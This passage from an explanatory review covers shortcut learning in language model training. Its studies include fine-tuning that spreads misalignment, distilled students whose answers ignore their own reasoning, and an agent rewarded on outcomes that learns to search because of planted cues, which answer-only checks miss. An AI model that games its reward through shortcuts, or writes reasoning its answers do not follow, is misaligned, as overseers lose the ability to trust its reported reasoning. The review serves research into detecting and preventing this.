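The model can keep what it already stored along that direction, but fine-tuning cannot add to it. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this constraint eliminated the measured misalignment while keeping 98% of the task performance that ordinary fine-tuning achieved. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

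The supporting theorem assumes that the unwanted factor pushes the weights more strongly and consistently than the task does. This is plausible for a persona that runs through every example, but a weak cue in a simple task may not do so, and the strongest direction could then belong to the task itself. The experiments tested whether unwanted behaviour spread to other subjects, so they do not show whether the method would prevent shortcuts in multi-step problems.

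### Students that ignore the trace

In distillation, a smaller student model learns from text written by a larger teacher model. When that text includes reasoning traces, distillation is a form of step supervision in which the teacher supplies the steps. The student's loss for the answer $y$ is $-\log p(y \mid x, z)$, which conditions on both the question $x$ and the trace $z$. If some feature of the question already predicts the answer, the student can make this loss small without using the trace. It may then write sensible reasoning but give an answer that does not depend on it.

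The teacher can make this more likely by writing unhelpful traces. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 100 explanations by GPT-3 and found that 42% added no new information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. With such explanations, a student can do almost as well by relying on the question alone.

Their first remedy changes how the teacher, a model with 20 billion parameters, chooses its words. The teacher is given the correct answer before it writes an explanation. The researchers compare each possible token's probability when the teacher has the correct answer with its probability when the answer is wrong or missing, and they give a bonus to tokens that the correct answer makes more likely. If a token has a probability of 20% with the correct answer and 5% with a wrong one, its bonus is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. A token that is equally likely in both cases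 gets no bonus.

One question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary generation, the teacher generated the explanation that the back is a body part and not a fruit. With the bonus for contrasting with the wrong answer, it generated the explanation that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain could not pick strawberries. In a human evaluation of 100 explanations, the share that supported the answer rose from 48% to 63%.

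The second remedy changes the student's training. The teacher also writes an explanation for a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that wrong answer after reading it. The same question now has different answers depending on the explanation, so the student can't predict the answer from the question alone. Only the answer counts toward the loss in these examples, so that the student does not learn to write misleading explanations.

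The researchers measured whether the student's explanations matched its answers by training another model to predict those answers, then comparing its accuracy with and without the explanations. By this measure, both remedies generally made the students more consistent on four question-answering datasets. Without the remedies, larger students were more likely to be inconsistent. However, the students' accuracy stayed about the same, and the main tests did not include questions on which a known shortcut would fail. Making a student follow its explanation also does not improve its accuracy if the shortcut has already shaped the explanation.

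In the second remedy, each example starts with a keyword that indicates whether the explanation leads to the correct answer or a wrong one. A student could therefore follow explanations only when the keyword marks them as misleading, and keep using the shortcut otherwise. The improvement in consistency suggests that the students learned more than this, but the training data do not rule out this strategy.

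CasCoD, a distillation method from 2024, trains the student model on two separate tasks. In one, the student generates a reasoning trace from the question, with no answer in the target text. In the other, it generates the answer from the question and the trace. This separation is meant to keep the student from producing an answer first and fitting its reasoning to it.

When the student writes the trace first, ordinary training already includes the same two terms, the trace loss $-\log p(z \mid x)$ and the answer loss $-\log p(y \mid x, z)$. Any benefit of separating them must therefore come from how training presents and weights the two tasks. The student still sees the question when it learns to answer, so it can still ignore the trace. *SCOTT* addresses this more directly with misleading explanations, which make the target answer to a question depend on the trace.

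### Rewarding only the final answer

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several traces for each problem, and training makes those that receive a high reward more likely. Outcome rewards depend only on the final answer, while process rewards also depend on scores that a person or another model gives the steps.

| Training method | Who writes the steps | What training judges |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only fine-tuning | No one | The answer |
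| Step supervision | A person, program or teacher model | Every token of the trace and answer |
| Outcome rewards | The model itself | The answer |
| Process rewards | The model itself | The steps, often with the answer |

If $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, outcome training tries to maximize

$$\sum_{z,\,y} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)\; r(y).$$

The reward $r$ does not depend on the trace $z$. If 60 traces reach the correct answer by sound reasoning and 20 reach it through a shortcut, all 80 receive the same reward. Outcome training therefore lets the model use written steps for extra computation but provides no direct information about which steps are correct. Unlike in teacher forcing, the model also practises continuing from its own text, including its mistakes.

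Outcome rewards do not always produce shortcuts. In experiments by Kong and colleagues, they more than doubled accuracy on new combinations of string functions in a model that had already learned from correct traces. A model will also lose rewards if it relies on a shortcut that often fails during training.

Models may stop writing reasoning steps when they don't have to. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared two rules for the format of a response. The strict rule required a thinking section followed by an answer section, while the flexible rule also accepted an answer section alone. Under the flexible rule, all the models stopped writing the thinking section, and accuracy was lower than under the strict rule in 21 of 24 comparisons across six models and four tasks. On GSM8K word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored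 85.5% under the flexible rule and 92.4% under the strict one.

The researchers conclude that the models learned to skip explicit reasoning. But the flexible rule allowed any text inside the answer section, so the models could have moved their steps there. The high GSM8K score makes this plausible, since answer-only fine-tuning left a smaller Qwen2.5 model at 19% on the same benchmark in experiments by Liang and colleagues. Checking the text inside the answer sections would show whether the models still wrote out reasoning steps.

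### Searching because of a label

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested planted cues under outcome rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is more useful. They rewarded the agent only if its final answer was correct.

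In each run, the researchers added one of three cues to all the factual questions: a made-up source label that mentioned a web index, a reference tag, or an instruction about how to mark the final answer. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems, where searching doesn't help. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems on which the model searched, with and without the cue. The DeepMath problems are harder than the GSM8K ones.

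| Cue | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 40.1 | 0.9 | 22.6 | 2.7 |
| Reference tag | 21.3 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Answer format instruction | 9.5 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 1.7 |

The agent had learned to search partly because of the cue. Someone who checked only final answers could easily miss this, because an agent can ignore a useless search result and still solve the problem. With the web index label, the search rate rose by 39 points, but accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer format instruction reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

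Cues that suggested programming, such as a code tag on the mathematics problems, did not have a comparable effect on factual questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues think this is because the agent had not improved at mathematics during training. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. When the researchers put the programming cues on factual questions instead, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. A cue therefore seems to work best when the agent learns the task paired with it and the cue's meaning fits the tool.

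The cue also had to be reliable. With the answer format instruction as the cue, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied a factual question in training, by 11.7 points when it did so 80% of the time, and not at all at 70%. This looks like a threshold, but each setting had only one training run, so its exact position is uncertain.

The researchers then added a penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call, as judged by GPT-5 Nano. Searches on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without a cue, and accuracy did not fall. This is a limited form of process reward, because it supervises the choice of tool but not the rest of the reasoning. The judge could easily recognize this shortcut, and a judge that made the same mistake as the agent would not prevent it.

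### Process rewards and altered arithmetic

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, offer a theory of why outcome rewards lead to shortcuts and process rewards prevent them. They divide the useful information in a problem into a shortcut feature $S$ and the intended reasoning $C$. Their first theorem assumes that $S$ is much easier to learn than $C$ and that, once $S$ is known, $C$ doesn't help predict the training reward. Under these assumptions, training favours a model whose internal representation contains no information about $C$ beyond what $S$ provides.

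The conclusion is reasonable, but it follows mostly from the assumptions. The theorem does not show when a real dataset contains such a feature or how much easier the feature must be to learn. The second theorem states that a model using only the shortcut has a loss of at least $(1-\eta)\delta$ on changed problems, where $\eta$ is the share of those problems on which the shortcut still works and $\delta$ is the minimum average loss on the rest. If $\eta$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the loss is at least 0.1. Training on more similar examples does not lower this bound, because the theorem assumes that the model uses only the shortcut.

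The third theorem assumes that the shortcut cannot produce valid intermediate steps, which is why process rewards exclude it. But a shortcut can sometimes fit every step in the training data. In the letter puzzles, a model could ignore the second operation's name and still write a perfect trace for every training problem. Process rewards would not have penalized this shortcut either, unless the training problems had included the missing combination.

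Chen, Zhang and colleagues took 472 mathematics problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a version of each with a changed rule. If the new rule is to add before multiplying, for example, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Outcome rewards, usual rules | Outcome rewards, changed rules | Process rewards, usual rules | Process rewards, changed rules |
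|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0 | 38.1 | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2 | 43.6 | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4 | 22.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |

Process rewards made little difference under the usual rules but a large difference under the changed rules. The models trained with outcome rewards often repeated the new rule correctly but then used the usual one in their calculations.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, using problems where a familiar symbol had a new meaning, such as a plus sign that stood for multiplication. The classifiers had to identify the symbol and the intended operation. In models trained with outcome rewards, they could identify the symbol but were near chance on the operation. In models trained with process rewards, the classifiers did much better on the operation in the deeper layers.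 These results fit the models' behaviour, but they come from a single run per model and do not show that the models used the information.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely more on memorized shortcuts, because the gap in accuracy between the usual and changed rules grew from 30 points in the smaller Qwen model to 36 in the larger one. But the larger model was more accurate under both sets of rules, and both models were about 55% as accurate under the changed rules as under the usual ones. The wider gap therefore mostly reflects the larger model's better performance on ordinary mathematics.

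In this experiment, the models had already learned the shortcut rule before the reward training began. The results do not include accuracy before that training, so they don't show whether outcome rewards strengthened the habit or failed to remove it. The paper gives few details about the training problems or how the process rewards scored the steps. If the models with process rewards had practised on changed rules, that could explain some of their advantage.
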